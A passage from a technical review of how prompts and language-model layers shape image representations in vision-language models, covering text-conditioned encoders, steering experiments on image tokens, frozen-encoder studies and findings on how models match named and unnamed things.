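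SteerViT's results on factory products show that telling an encoder what to look for has limits. When Ruthardt and colleagues asked it for "the anomaly" in an object, it located defects nearly as well as the best specialised system they compared (82.1 against 84.5). It was good at finding irregular textures, but could not reliably detect a metal nut that was the wrong way round. The nut was undamaged, so detecting the fault required knowing which way round it should be.

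The grey banana would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give a text-conditioned encoder the same grey picture with the prompts "the fruit" and "the banana", then apply colour probes trained on other objects. If the probes detected yellow more reliably with the second prompt, the text encoder's knowledge could be the cause, but the word might also just have helped the image encoder recognise the banana. The invented velm could distinguish these explanations if two text encoders had been trained on texts that gave it different colours and the image encoder had never been trained on colour pictures of it. The retrieval and question-answering scores above cannot reveal such an effect, so the evidence so far shows that these encoders are sensitive to instructions, while their sensitivity to knowledge remains mostly untested.

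### Where language should enter

Giving an encoder the prompt early could help it preserve relevant details before it discards them. A standard encoder may lose a detail such as the cable across the walkway before anyone asks about it. Early text also lets the user control how the encoder processes the image. In SteerViT, the user can weaken the text's influence by multiplying every learned α by a number between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.6, the DINOv2 version of SteerViT did slightly better on ordinary visual tasks than DINOv2 itself.

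This case is strongest when the encoder would otherwise lose the detail. DINOv2 had already kept most of what the fruit-bowl test required, and adding text after the encoder was enough to bring it out. In a complete vision-language model, the language model can also use the question to pick out relevant details from the image tokens, which may be one reason QA-ViT gained so little in LLaVA-1.5.

A prompt that is wrong about what the picture contains could bias the encoder. This is a particular concern for SteerViT because its predictions p_i add up to 1 across the patches and its training phrases refer to things in the picture, so it is not trained to indicate that something is absent. If a user asks about a cable when the walkway is clear, the encoder may emphasise whatever looks most like a cable. Wrong descriptions made retrieval worse in the test, but the test did not show whether they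 make the encoder represent things that are not there.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, argue more broadly for keeping language at a model's boundary instead of using it as the internal representation. They regard language as a form of compression in which a word works like an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share, and much of what a person sees has no entry. They cite experiments in which describing a face made it harder to recognise later, and note that people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic and reason about other minds.

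A comparison by Hsieh and colleagues fits this argument. They built a second version of FocalLens that passes the image and the instruction through a whole vision-language model and takes one vector from the end. It did slightly better than the CLIP version on facial attributes that are easy to name, such as smiling. But at finding other pictures of the same person, it scored 14.5, against 46.8 for the CLIP version. A person's identity is hard to put into words, and the researchers suspect that the language model's vectors are biased towards what text can express. The two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model.

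The objection applies less to SteerViT, which keeps visual vectors and uses language only to adjust them. Xie and Alanwar review human evidence that also gives some support to letting language influence perception. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers distinguish the two faster, but they lose this advantage while doing another verbal task.

Xie and Alanwar's experiments point to a risk for any system that learns from text and images together. In one, they added a visual tag identifying the task to every frame of a robot's training images. The robot's control model never learned to use the tag, because the instructions already gave it the same information. If the questions in an encoder's training data often reveal the answers, giving the encoder text could likewise reduce what it learns from the picture. The joint models of 2019 had the opposite weakness,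 making little use of captions when predicting what an image region contained.

Giving the encoder text early also takes more time and memory. CoVFT increased the time per answer from 77 to 88 milliseconds and used 13.5 per cent more peak memory than ordinary training of the encoder. The larger problem is that features computed for one question cannot be reused for another. In a conversation of twenty questions about one photograph, a text-conditioned encoder may have to process the photograph twenty times instead of once. To search a million photographs, SteerViT would have to encode them all again for each new description.

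Only the output of the layers before the text enters can be reused. Those layers make up the first half of the encoder in CoVFT but almost none of it in SteerViT. QART avoids the problem by storing V(I) and rerunning only its own smaller modules, though these also take time. When Balaji and colleagues processed one question at a time, LLaVA-1.5 ran 0.87 times as fast with QART as without it. With eight at a time, it ran 1.53 times as fast, because the shorter input to the language model saved more time than the modules added.

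## How a prompt changes image tokens inside the language model

A question that cannot reach the encoder may still change the image tokens inside the language model, without changing V(I). Most language models use causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the question must come before the image tokens to affect them.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, measured how the prompt changes image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. When the image came before the prompt, swapping the prompt for another of the same length changed the image tokens by exactly 0.0 in every layer. When the prompt came first, the image tokens in deep layers changed by up to 155.7. This measure has no natural scale, so the result shows that the tokens changed but not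 whether the change was useful.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* that PaliGemma2 instead lets the image tokens and the user's instruction attend to each other. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, but they cannot attend to a question that comes after the image.

### What happens when the question comes first

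According to *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, most developers' instructions recommend putting the image before the question, so in ordinary use the question does not change the image tokens. The recommendation seems sound, since four of the five models in the study did worse with the question first. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 35.1 to 27.0 per cent on NaturalBench, which gives credit only when a model answers a whole group of related questions correctly.

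When the question came before the image, it changed the image tokens. The researchers examined them with the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into the word that the language model would predict from it. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, patches that had produced generic words now produced "adult", "chase" and "child". But more than two thousand image tokens typically separated the question from the answer, and the final position attended to the question less than half as much as when the question came last.

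Asking the question both before and after the picture brought accuracy on NaturalBench back to 35.0 per cent. This was no better than asking it only afterwards, so the changed image tokens gave no measurable benefit there. On Winoground, which tests matching pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order, the model scored 37.5 per cent when asked twice and 31.8 per cent when asked only afterwards. Part of that gain could come from reading the question twice. On open-ended questions about photographs, the model did slightly worse when asked twice than when asked only afterwards (82.1 against 83.4).

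### A mark on the relevant objects

Song, Lepori and Pavlick tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, using probes on the image tokens to identify which shapes a question was about. Each picture in the main experiment contained three coloured shapes, each covering a four-by-four block of image tokens. The questions asked how many shapes were red, whether there was a circle, or what lay above the green square. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probes were near chance in the early layers and most accurate in the middle to late ones.

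The spatial questions show that the model does more than match the word "red" to red patches, which might be all it does for a question about red shapes. "What shapes are above the green square?" mentions neither the colour nor the form of the shapes above the square, so the model has to work out which shapes are meant before it can mark them.

To test whether the model uses the mark, the researchers built a steering vector. They ran each picture with two questions, one about a given object and one not, and averaged the difference in that object's tokens over many pictures. They then added the vector, across 15 neighbouring layers, to the tokens of an object the question was not about, or subtracted it from the tokens of an object the question was about. In a picture with one green shape, they added the vector to a blue cross, and the model answered "2" when asked how many green shapes there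 were.

The researchers tested steering on 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly without it. Steering produced the intended wrong answer in about 60 per cent of cases for counting and nearly all cases for the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length did so less often. At high strengths, random vectors could also turn a "yes" into a "no" or a 1 into a 0, presumably by damaging the tokens, so the researchers kept the steering strength below that level.

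A vector from one task usually worked in the others, although the one from spatial questions worked poorly for counting. Vectors from the coloured shapes also worked on 100 photographs with a few well-separated objects. When the researchers asked what was to the left of a bottle and moved the mark to another object, the model named a wine glass instead of the correct object. The mark therefore seems to mean something like "this is what the question is about", whatever the object or task.

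InternVL3 gave broadly similar results, but the vectors for counting and yes-or-no questions worked well only after the researchers left out pairs of questions built on negation, such as "red" and "not red".

### Stronger colours and shapes in later layers

The second finding concerns how strongly the marked object's tokens represent its colour and shape. For each colour and shape, Song, Lepori and Pavlick computed a direction by subtracting the average vector of all objects from the average vector of objects with that attribute. They used pictures with no text before them, so the directions came from the pictures alone. The further an object's tokens point along the direction for red, for example, the more strongly they represent red.

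A prompt to focus on shape strengthened the image tokens' representation of each object's shape more than that of its colour, and a prompt to focus on colour did the reverse. But in a test with 36 pictures of single objects, tokens were more alike when the objects shared a shape than when they shared a colour, even when the question was about colour.

Attributes also grew stronger when the question did not mention them. For example, asking what was to the left of the blue square strengthened both the colour and the shape of the object on the left. Colours and shapes that were absent from the picture changed comparatively little. The strengthening happened several layers after the mark became readable, which suggests that the model first identifies the relevant object and then emphasises its properties.

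To see whether the later processing affects the answer, the researchers froze the relevant object's tokens, so that they kept their values from a chosen layer onwards. They measured confidence by the logit gap. Here M is the model's raw score for a colour or shape name at layer l:

Gap_l = M_l(attribute of the relevant object) − M_l(attribute of the other object)

ΔGap_l = Gap_l(frozen) − Gap_l(normal)

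A negative ΔGap means that freezing made the model less confident in the right answer. As an invented example, suppose the gap shrinks from 5 to 2.5. If there were only two possible answers, the probability of the right one would fall from 99.3 to 92.4 per cent, so the model would still answer correctly.

Freezing reduced the final gap at every layer where the researchers tried it, including the last ones, where the strengthening was greatest. However, freezing blocks everything later layers would have written into those tokens, not just the stronger colours and shapes. A more specific intervention supports the researchers' interpretation. Adding the direction for the right colour to the relevant object's tokens widened the gap, and subtracting it narrowed it. The same change to the other object's tokens had much less effect. The model reads the attribute from the relevant object's tokens,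 but it is still unclear how much of its normal confidence depends on the strengthening.

The researchers note that they relied heavily on artificial pictures with fixed layouts and measured only colour and shape. They also take the lower success rate in counting as a sign that the model does not rely on the mark alone.

### Prompts that change the answer and leave the picture alone

A prompt can greatly affect what a model reports without changing any image token. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They defined shape bias as

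shape bias = answers by shape / (answers by shape + answers by texture)

People score 96 per cent on this measure. ResNet-50, an older image classifier, scores 22, and a large CLIP encoder on its own scores about 60. Most of the vision-language models, which date from 2024 or earlier, score somewhat above 60.

Changing only the prompt moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49 and 72 per cent, with little effect on how often the model named one of the two objects. The researchers found the most effective prompts by automatic search on the same pictures they used for the test, so the range shows what is possible rather than what a typical user would see. Instructions affect people too: in an earlier experiment, their shape bias fell to about 70 per cent when they were told to go by texture.

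The encoder's output evidently contained both cues, since the prompt could bring out either. Yet in the three models where the researchers could inspect the probabilities, one answer received nearly all the probability, and the runner-up was usually not the object that the other cue suggested. They conclude that the language model selects between the cues. In LLaVA, one of the model families they tested, the user's question normally follows the picture. With that order, the question cannot have altered the image tokens, only how the model used them. For such a model, the fairest answer to the question in the title is that a prompt can change how the model describes the picture.

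*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) finds similar evidence using pictures that people can see in two ways, accompanied by a hint about the first letter of the answer. Most of the hint's influence passed from the hint to the final position in layers 15 to 20. Attention to the image tokens changed relatively little, although the researchers had expected the hint to change how the text positions attended to them.

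### Adding "red" from a text-only model

Gan and colleagues changed image tokens with vectors from a language model that had never processed a picture. They took a direction for "red" from Gemma-2-9B, the model from which PaliGemma2-10B was built. They showed PaliGemma2 a plain yellow-orange image and added the direction to its image tokens at layer 20:

h′ = h + α · v_red

As the strength α increased, the most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange at about 50, and to red above 75.

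The experiment supports the claim that later layers read colour from image tokens along a direction that also represents the word "red" in text. This is narrower than the researchers' claim, in a blog post of the same title, that adding the vector is "changing how it sees" as well as what the model reports. The researchers added the vector themselves, so the result shows that such an addition would work, but not that the model ever adds a colour on its own. If a layer inferred "yellow" from "banana" and wrote it into the tokens of a grey banana, later layers could easily treat it as a colour in the picture.

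The researchers also used vectors for general ideas such as counting and spatial relations. For spatial questions, steering only the image tokens of PaliGemma2-3B raised accuracy from 76.0 to 78.7 per cent, while steering only the text tokens raised it to 83.3. The test had 150 questions, so the first gain is four more correct answers. PaliGemma2's image and text tokens can attend to each other, so changing one set may affect the other in later layers. Idefics3 uses ordinary causal attention, and steering its text tokens also helped more, raising accuracy from 73.3 to 80.0 per cent, compared with 76.7 for its image tokens. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the model processes the question.

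### What the language model does to image tokens without a question

Even when the image comes before the prompt, the language model's layers still change the image tokens, so the model's knowledge could affect them independently of the prompt.

*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaVA's image tokens at each layer with the original output of its CLIP encoder. It measured similarity by whether the items closest to each other in one set of vectors were also closest in the other. Similarity dropped sharply after the early layers and stayed low, apart from a slight recovery in the middle layers. The researchers attribute the drop to the training signal, which comes only from text. Training on a caption about people holding a large flag, for example, does little to make the model retain the flag's colour or the number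 of people.

Their remedy, VIRAL, adds a second training objective that keeps the image tokens close to the features of a vision model:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i sim( P(e_i), y_i )

Here e_i is an image token at layer 16, y_i is the vision model's vector for the same patch, P is a small trained network and sim is cosine similarity. With CLIP's own features as the target, accuracy on a test of spatial relations rose from 40.1 to 44.5 per cent, but the score on a general benchmark fell. With DINOv2 features as the target, accuracy rose to 48.6 per cent and the general score improved slightly. At inference the model still received only the output of its frozen CLIP encoder, so that output must have contained more spatial information than the language model had learned to use in ordinary training.

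*LatentLens* (2026) reports that image tokens change little inside the language model, with a cosine similarity to their starting values that is often above 0.8 through the middle layers. This is compatible with the finding of drift, because a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, which leaves room for considerable change. If all image tokens share a large common component, each can stay close to its starting value while the small differences that determine its nearest neighbours change. *LatentLens* also kept the language model frozen, whereas Yoon and colleagues' models had adapted to pictures.

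*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) finds that image tokens placed in the input sequence gradually move closer to the text tokens. In designs that feed visual features into separate layers instead, those features stay apart from the text tokens. The movement towards text makes it plausible that the language model adds conceptual knowledge to the image tokens, but a change of format could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues' colour probes showed no sign of added knowledge.

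### Attention to a goal or conceptual knowledge

Song, Lepori and Pavlick's results are evidence that a goal affects the image tokens, but they show little about conceptual knowledge, because marking the red shapes takes no knowledge of the world beyond the picture. Any colour could also go with any shape, so a shape gave no clue to its colour. Absent colours stayed weak in this setting, but this does not tell us whether yellow would stay weak in the image tokens for a grey banana, since bananas are usually yellow.

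*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* reports the closest thing to an effect of knowledge. It tested how well LLaVA-OneVision's image tokens matched the names of the things in each region of driving photographs, with and without a sentence before the image giving the time of day and type of road. The sentence raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2 for highways at night, but only from 69.7 to 70.4 for city streets by day. An irrelevant sentence about croissants and tea lowered both scores slightly, and the wrong description of the scene lowered them more.

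The sentence did not tell the model where the cars or the road were, so the model may have benefited by drawing on what such scenes usually look like. The larger gain at night fits this explanation, since the model has to infer more from dark pictures. But the test compared image vectors with word vectors, so a fitting description may simply have brought the two closer together. Naming the right object before a picture also helped to match the object's parts across photographs, but only by 0.4 points.

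The steering method could provide a better test if the question identified an object by a fact that isn't visible. Researchers could teach a language model from text alone that velms, the invented fruit, are poisonous, and then ask "Which of these is dangerous to eat?" before showing it a drawing of a velm and two other fruits. If the mark appeared on the velm's tokens, but not when the model was taught that velms are harmless, conceptual knowledge would have changed how the model represents the picture. If the model answered correctly without the mark, it probably combined the picture with its knowledge at the text positions.

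### Where the encoder ends

Whether such an effect would count as a change in the encoder depends partly on how the encoder is defined. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) argue that the encoder should be seen as extending into the language model. When image tokens entered the language model in their version of LLaVA, the words most similar to them were unrelated strings such as "_status". By the last layer, the patches of a cat produced words like "tail" and "belly". Nobody had trained the model to translate patches into words, so the language model had apparently learned to do some of the visual processing.

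They also trained a version in which image tokens could not take in information through attention inside the language model, although text tokens could still attend to them. With a language model of 3 billion parameters, the average score fell from 39.3 to 24.9 per cent on vision-centred benchmarks and from 27.4 to 10.7 per cent on text and chart benchmarks. With 7 billion parameters, both averages fell by only 4.2 points. The processing of image tokens inside the language model evidently matters, but how much varies greatly between models.

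LLaViT, a vision-language model design, gives image tokens separate attention weights in all layers of the language model and lets them attend to one another in both directions. It also combines features from three levels of the encoder. On vision-centred benchmarks, it gained 8.3 points with the smaller language model and 5.7 with the larger, compared with about 1 point on benchmarks that depend on knowledge. The separate weights start as copies of the language model's and then adapt to images. The benefit of this adaptation suggests that weights learned from text are not ideal for visual processing.

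*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* supports the idea that part of the language model acts as an extended encoder. In LLaVA-OneVision, the information needed to separate objects from their surroundings built up until layers 14 and 15, then dropped steeply. The layers up to that point do something like an encoder's work, which may let a language model make up for some weaknesses in the image features it receives. The later layers seem to contribute more to producing the answer than to representing the image.

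It makes sense to keep the word "encoder" for the network before the connector, because that network has its own weights and often its own training history, and developers can freeze or replace it separately. Even if the wider definition included every layer of the language model, the prompt would affect the image tokens only if it came before the picture or if the model let image tokens attend to later text. Otherwise, the image tokens would be the same for every question, and a system could store and reuse them. The language model's knowledge would, however, be part of this wider encoder by definition, because the language model's weights process every image token.

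Pylyshyn's distinction depends more on where an effect occurs than on what it is called. He accepted that goals and knowledge could act after early vision had finished, and Song, Lepori and Pavlick's mark appears well after the encoder has separated the shapes. Knowledge acting in these layers could still change what the model reports about a building site, but it could not restore a detail that V(I) has lost.

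## What the language model adds to a frozen encoder

When developers freeze an image encoder, any conceptual knowledge the full system displays must come from the encoder's earlier training, the connector, or the language model. Experiments with frozen encoders can therefore show how much conceptual knowledge the full system can appear to have even though its encoder has learned nothing from the language model.

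### Recognising birds without training on the word "bird"

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can apply a category word to pictures when its training included that word only in text. They connected DINOv2, an image encoder trained only on images, to Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They kept the encoder and language models frozen and trained only the connector. The 17,336 pictures showed 1,216 kinds of thing, such as sparrows and koalas, which belong to 53 broader categories, such as birds and animals.

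The model was trained on yes-or-no questions about what was in a picture, such as "Is there a koala in this image?" All the specific kinds appeared in training, but the researchers withheld some or all of the questions about broader categories. In one series, they randomly removed between 10 and 100 per cent of the links between specific and broader categories, so a model might learn to call crows birds but never be asked whether a picture of a parrot contained a bird. In the other, they removed whole categories, from 10 of the 53 up to all of them. When they removed all the links or all the categories, the training questions named only specific kinds.

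The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". A model that always gives the more common answer does badly because its F1 for the other answer is zero. Random guessing scores roughly 50.

The systems with pretrained language models beat the majority baseline on withheld categories at every level. The larger Qwen3-8B scored 78.4 with all the broader categories withheld, against a majority baseline of 39.2. It could usually recognize that a picture of a sparrow contained a bird, although the connector's training had included no questions about birds.

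To check whether this ability came from what the language model had learned from text, Xu and colleagues repeated the training with language models whose weights were random. These systems recognised the specific kinds in new pictures very well, so the connector can learn that task without a pretrained language model. But they scored close to chance on broader categories when training had included none. In a random network, the word "bird" has no particular relation to "sparrow". The pretrained models had learned such relations, scoring 78.5 and 88.5 on text questions about whether one thing is a type of another, against a baseline of 46.7.

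Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP, which was trained on captions that must have included the word "bird" very often, made no significant difference (t = 0.91, p = 0.45). The researchers call the two encoders statistically equivalent, which is a little too strong, because with three training runs for each set-up the test could have missed a modest benefit from captions. Still, the effect appeared with DINOv2, which had never processed text.

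Only the connector had changed, though a user who saw only the answers might think that the system's vision had acquired the concept of a bird. The connector may have learned, from corrections passed back through the language model, to represent birds in a way that fits the language model's categories.

### What the encoder has to supply

The language model could not do this with arbitrary pictures. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the names across categories, so that "crow" went with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus, Qwen3-8B's score on the broader categories fell to 50.0. When they shuffled names only within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins and "cardinal" with eagles, it scored 79.8, about the same as with the correct names.

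If the language model only applied the rule that crows are birds, both shuffles should have worked equally well. The researchers conclude that members of a category also have to resemble one another in the encoder's output. The average similarity between DINOv2's vectors within a category was 0.27 with the correct pictures and 0.12 after the shuffle across categories. Among the 53 categories, the models did better on those whose members look more alike (p < 0.01). How well the language model performed on a category in text made no detectable difference (p = 0.96).

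One plausible reason is that mapping similar pictures to similar image tokens is easiest for the connector. If all the birds lie close together in the encoder's output, the connector can map them to a region that the language model treats as birds. If the pictures labelled with bird names are kayaks, hummus and bandages, the connector has to handle each one separately. It can make the language model answer "yes" to "crow" for a kayak without giving the kayak's tokens any of the other features that crows share with other birds.

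A smaller experiment tested whether the language model could apply a category name to any group of visually similar images. The researchers swapped names between whole categories, for example giving bird names to school supplies and school-supply names to birds. The score on the broader categories was 51.5 with swapped names and 57.5 with the original names, and the difference was not significant. Both scores are above the majority baseline of 34.7, but 51.5 is close to the score expected from random guessing, so this is weak evidence that the language model can attach "bird" to any coherent set of pictures.

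These results suggest that the encoder represented birds as similar to one another and the language model added the word for them. The results may not extend to other kinds of knowledge. The researchers also wanted to test whether a model trained on "below" could answer questions about "above", but their models did not learn the training task.

### Larger language models on the same encoder

Keeping the encoder fixed and changing only the language model shows more directly what the language model contributes. Lee and colleagues did this with four sizes of Qwen3, training a connector for each in the same way. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about pictures and diagrams, accuracy rose from 31.9 per cent with 4 billion parameters to 41.3 with 8 billion and 45.3 with 14 billion, then levelled off at 43.4 with 32 billion. GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters, reached 56.8,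 though they trained and tested it somewhat differently.

Much of what the language model adds is knowledge and reasoning that needs no image. GLM-5.2 scored 42.3 per cent on the same questions with the images removed, more than the two smallest Qwen3 models scored with the images. The images helped most where they contained data that the question text did not repeat. In accounting, for example, they raised GLM-5.2's accuracy on a related test from 36.7 to 56.7 per cent.

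The pattern was different on the six single-image tasks of BLINK, which test skills such as judging which of two points is closer. Guessing would score 41.9 per cent. With the same encoder, accuracy rose from 44.4 per cent with the smallest Qwen3 to 52.6 with the 32-billion-parameter version, but was only 50.9 with GLM-5.2, which is more than twenty times as large as that version.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether GLM-5.2 builds concepts out of simple visual features or receives them already formed. The logit lens reads every layer as if it were the last, so they also used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in an image token would alter each word's final score after all the remaining layers. On a photograph of a dog on grass, the Jacobian lens read the dog's patches as "dog" from layer 12 of 78. With the logit lens, "dog" became the leading word for those patches only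 in the middle layers, which had suggested that the model builds the concept itself.

A linear probe on the connector's output separated object patches from background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The language model's layers together added at most 0.03. In this system, the image tokens seem to contain the concept of a dog before they reach the language model, which mainly puts it into words. The researchers found no comparable early signal in the smaller Qwen3 systems, so the division of work may vary between systems. In any case, a word's late appearance under the logit lens is weak evidence that the language model created the concept.

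### Making up for weakened image features

A language model can also supply visual context that the encoder's vectors lack. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested how well two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, BakLLaVA, identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. All three models use the same CLIP encoder. A patch of fur is hard to recognise as an ear without the head around it, so the task depends on combining information across patches.

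The test covered 2,840 marked parts in 567 photographs. The researchers applied the logit lens to the image tokens at each part and noted how high the part's name ranked in the language model's vocabulary V. The score is

r = 1 − log(rank) / log |V|

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a name ranked eighth scores 0.80 and one ranked hundredth still scores 0.56. Each part's score came from its highest-scoring patch, and all three models averaged about 0.8 or higher.

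Takishita and colleagues then used attention knockout to isolate the part from the rest of the picture. Blocking attention only in the language model lowered the scores slightly, which suggests that the encoder had already supplied most of the needed information. Blocking it in both networks lowered the scores sharply. When it was blocked only in the encoder, the scores recovered most of the way to normal, which suggests that the language model can also contribute substantially.

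In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the language model fully compensated when the researchers blocked the last six of the encoder's 24 layers. The smaller models recovered less. As more layers were blocked, the names became readable only in later layers of the language model, as expected if those layers were doing work that the encoder normally does.

This recovery was limited. Blocking attention in the last 18 layers did about as much damage as blocking it in all 24. The paper concludes that the first six layers extract something the language model cannot replace. But if scores are about the same with and without attention in those six layers, the lasting loss more likely comes from the middle layers.

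The language model's layers combine information across image tokens in every run. This second pass matters mainly when the encoder has not already combined that information, so the division of labour can be adaptive, as the paper describes it, without the model detecting a fault in the encoder's output. The knockout also left most of V(I) intact. The patches around the ear still exchanged information with one another and could represent a cat, so the language model restored a connection between patches rather than a detail missing from the encoder's whole output.

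Conceptual knowledge may have helped too. A language model that has recognised a cat could rank the words for all of a cat's parts higher. This would improve the score, which measures how high "ear" ranks at the ear but not whether "tail" has risen there as well. Counting the wrong parts that rise under knockout would show how much of the recovery came from visual information and how much from conceptual knowledge.

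### Complete models that do worse than their encoders

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They compared complete models with the models' own frozen encoders on tasks that need no outside knowledge. In one task, the model gets a picture with one marked point and a second picture with four, and has to choose which of the four matches the first.

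To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared the vector at the first point with the vectors at the four candidates and chose the most similar candidate. For depth, they trained a small network on the encoder's vectors. The table gives the results, in per cent, for DINOv2 and the model built on it.

| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
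| Matching points across views or lighting | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Judging which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The complete model did barely better with the picture than with a blank image, and it did worse on two tasks. Models built on CLIP, SigLIP and an encoder trained on ImageNet labels showed similar gaps. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was not the best on any of them.

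The comparison favours the encoder, because the researchers chose a suitable calculation for each task, while the complete model had to work out from the question what to compare. Fu and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording was the obstacle by adding trained vectors to the prompt, which helped only slightly. They also repeated the direct comparison on the image tokens inside the language model and found that the information was generally still there, though it declined in the final layer on some tasks.

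They then trained the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language model produced the largest improvement on most tasks. In the matching tasks, it also increased the language model's attention to the marked points. They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck.

Lee and colleagues later froze both GLM-5.2 and the encoder and trained only the connector on 1,000 examples. Accuracy at matching points across views rose from 26.2 to 56.4 per cent. With the much smaller Qwen3-32B, it rose to 53.5 per cent. Both language models could evidently use the encoder's information once the connector presented it in a suitable form, so the low accuracy before training may have been due as much to the connection between the encoder and the language model as to the language model itself.

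Takishita et al. and Fu et al. can both be right because they measured different steps. Takishita et al. tested whether the name of a part could be read from the image tokens, while Fu et al. tested whether the model could compare two places in pictures and answer correctly. In both studies, the image tokens contained useful information well into the language model. Training on captions and questions gives a language model much practice at naming what a patch shows but little at comparing patches it has no words for. The same model could therefore repair the representation of an ear but fail to match two unnamed points.

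### Things with names and things without

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by comparing how well models match things that have names with how well they match things that do not. On photographs of bicycles, for example, one marked point might be a pedal and another the place where two tubes of the frame meet. They also compared familiar shapes such as stars with computer-generated squiggles, and celebrities with invented faces. In each case the model chose among four candidates.

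The table below gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B in per cent. The last column comes from comparing image tokens directly, using whichever layer of the language model worked best.

| What the model had to match | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Points without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
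| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Invented faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

Part of the difference is visual, since the unnamed things were also harder to match from the image tokens. But for points and shapes, the model's answers fell much further below the results from its image tokens when the things had no name. With faces, the shortfall was nearly the same for both groups (7.6 and 8.4 points), so the evidence from faces is weaker for this model.

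The effect of written reasoning is a clue to the cause. It helped more with named points, because the model could write that both points were on the nose cone and match the words. With squiggles, it reduced accuracy by 19 percentage points because the model had no names to use and relied on its own inaccurate descriptions.

The researchers next taught Qwen3-VL-2B a name for each squiggle, showing it one picture at a time so that it got no practice at comparing images. Its accuracy at matching squiggles rose from 29.0 per cent to 86.0 per cent with the names of ordinary objects such as "cup", 70.2 per cent with people's names and 62.8 per cent with random strings. All three kinds of name also helped Gemma-3-4B, but random strings helped it most. The shapes were the same before and after training, so a change in visual difficulty cannot explain the gain. But learning the names also gave the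 models practice at telling these shapes apart. A control group that learned some other fact about each squiggle would show how much the names themselves mattered.

Models can also learn to match images without relying on names. After training on 1,000 pairs of squiggles without any names, Qwen3-VL-2B matched new squiggles of the same complexity with 98.7 per cent accuracy. It had never trained on mazes, but it scored between 82 and 99 per cent on all but the most complex small mazes. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that models rely on names because of their training, not because of a limit in their design.

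One of their examples may show a language model adding knowledge to an image token. In Gemma-3-12B, the logit lens decoded a patch from a picture of the singer Jungkook as "Jungkook" around layer 34. In the deepest layers, it decoded the same patch as "BTS", the name of his group, which a portrait doesn't show. But the encoder may have learned this association from captions, or the language model may have been preparing a likely next word.

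### Failing to see and failing to know

A wrong answer can also mean that the model recognised what was in the image but did not know the fact. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of four open models on questions such as where an insect is native to or when the actor in a photograph was born. They first removed every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank image.

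For each remaining question, the researchers checked whether the model recognised the thing shown by requiring it to answer yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same type. If it passed but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name included, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?". A correct second answer showed that the model had the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the picture.

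When shown animals and plants, the models failed to recognise the subject in 6 to 26 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In 13 to 21 per cent, they recognised it but gave the correct fact only after being told its name. In 51 to 64 per cent, they recognised it but got the fact wrong even when the question named it. For celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, that last figure was about 37 per cent. By this count, missing knowledge caused more errors than failed recognition.

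The recognition test is lenient, however. A model that can identify a moth only roughly may still rule out three randomly chosen moths or other insects, and Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass while representing the object too coarsely to answer the question. Some errors attributed to missing knowledge may therefore be due to poor visual representation. Conversely, a model may fail the recognition test even though its encoder represents the moth's markings well, because the language model lacks information about what a Pale Tussock Moth looks like.

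In the cases where adding the name helped, the system had recognised the picture and the language model had the relevant knowledge, but the system did not use that knowledge in its answer until the name was added. According to two earlier studies cited by Vo and colleagues, this happens because the model identifies what the picture shows so late in its layers that too few remain to look up the fact. Asking the model to name the thing first can help, because it then starts the lookup from a word.

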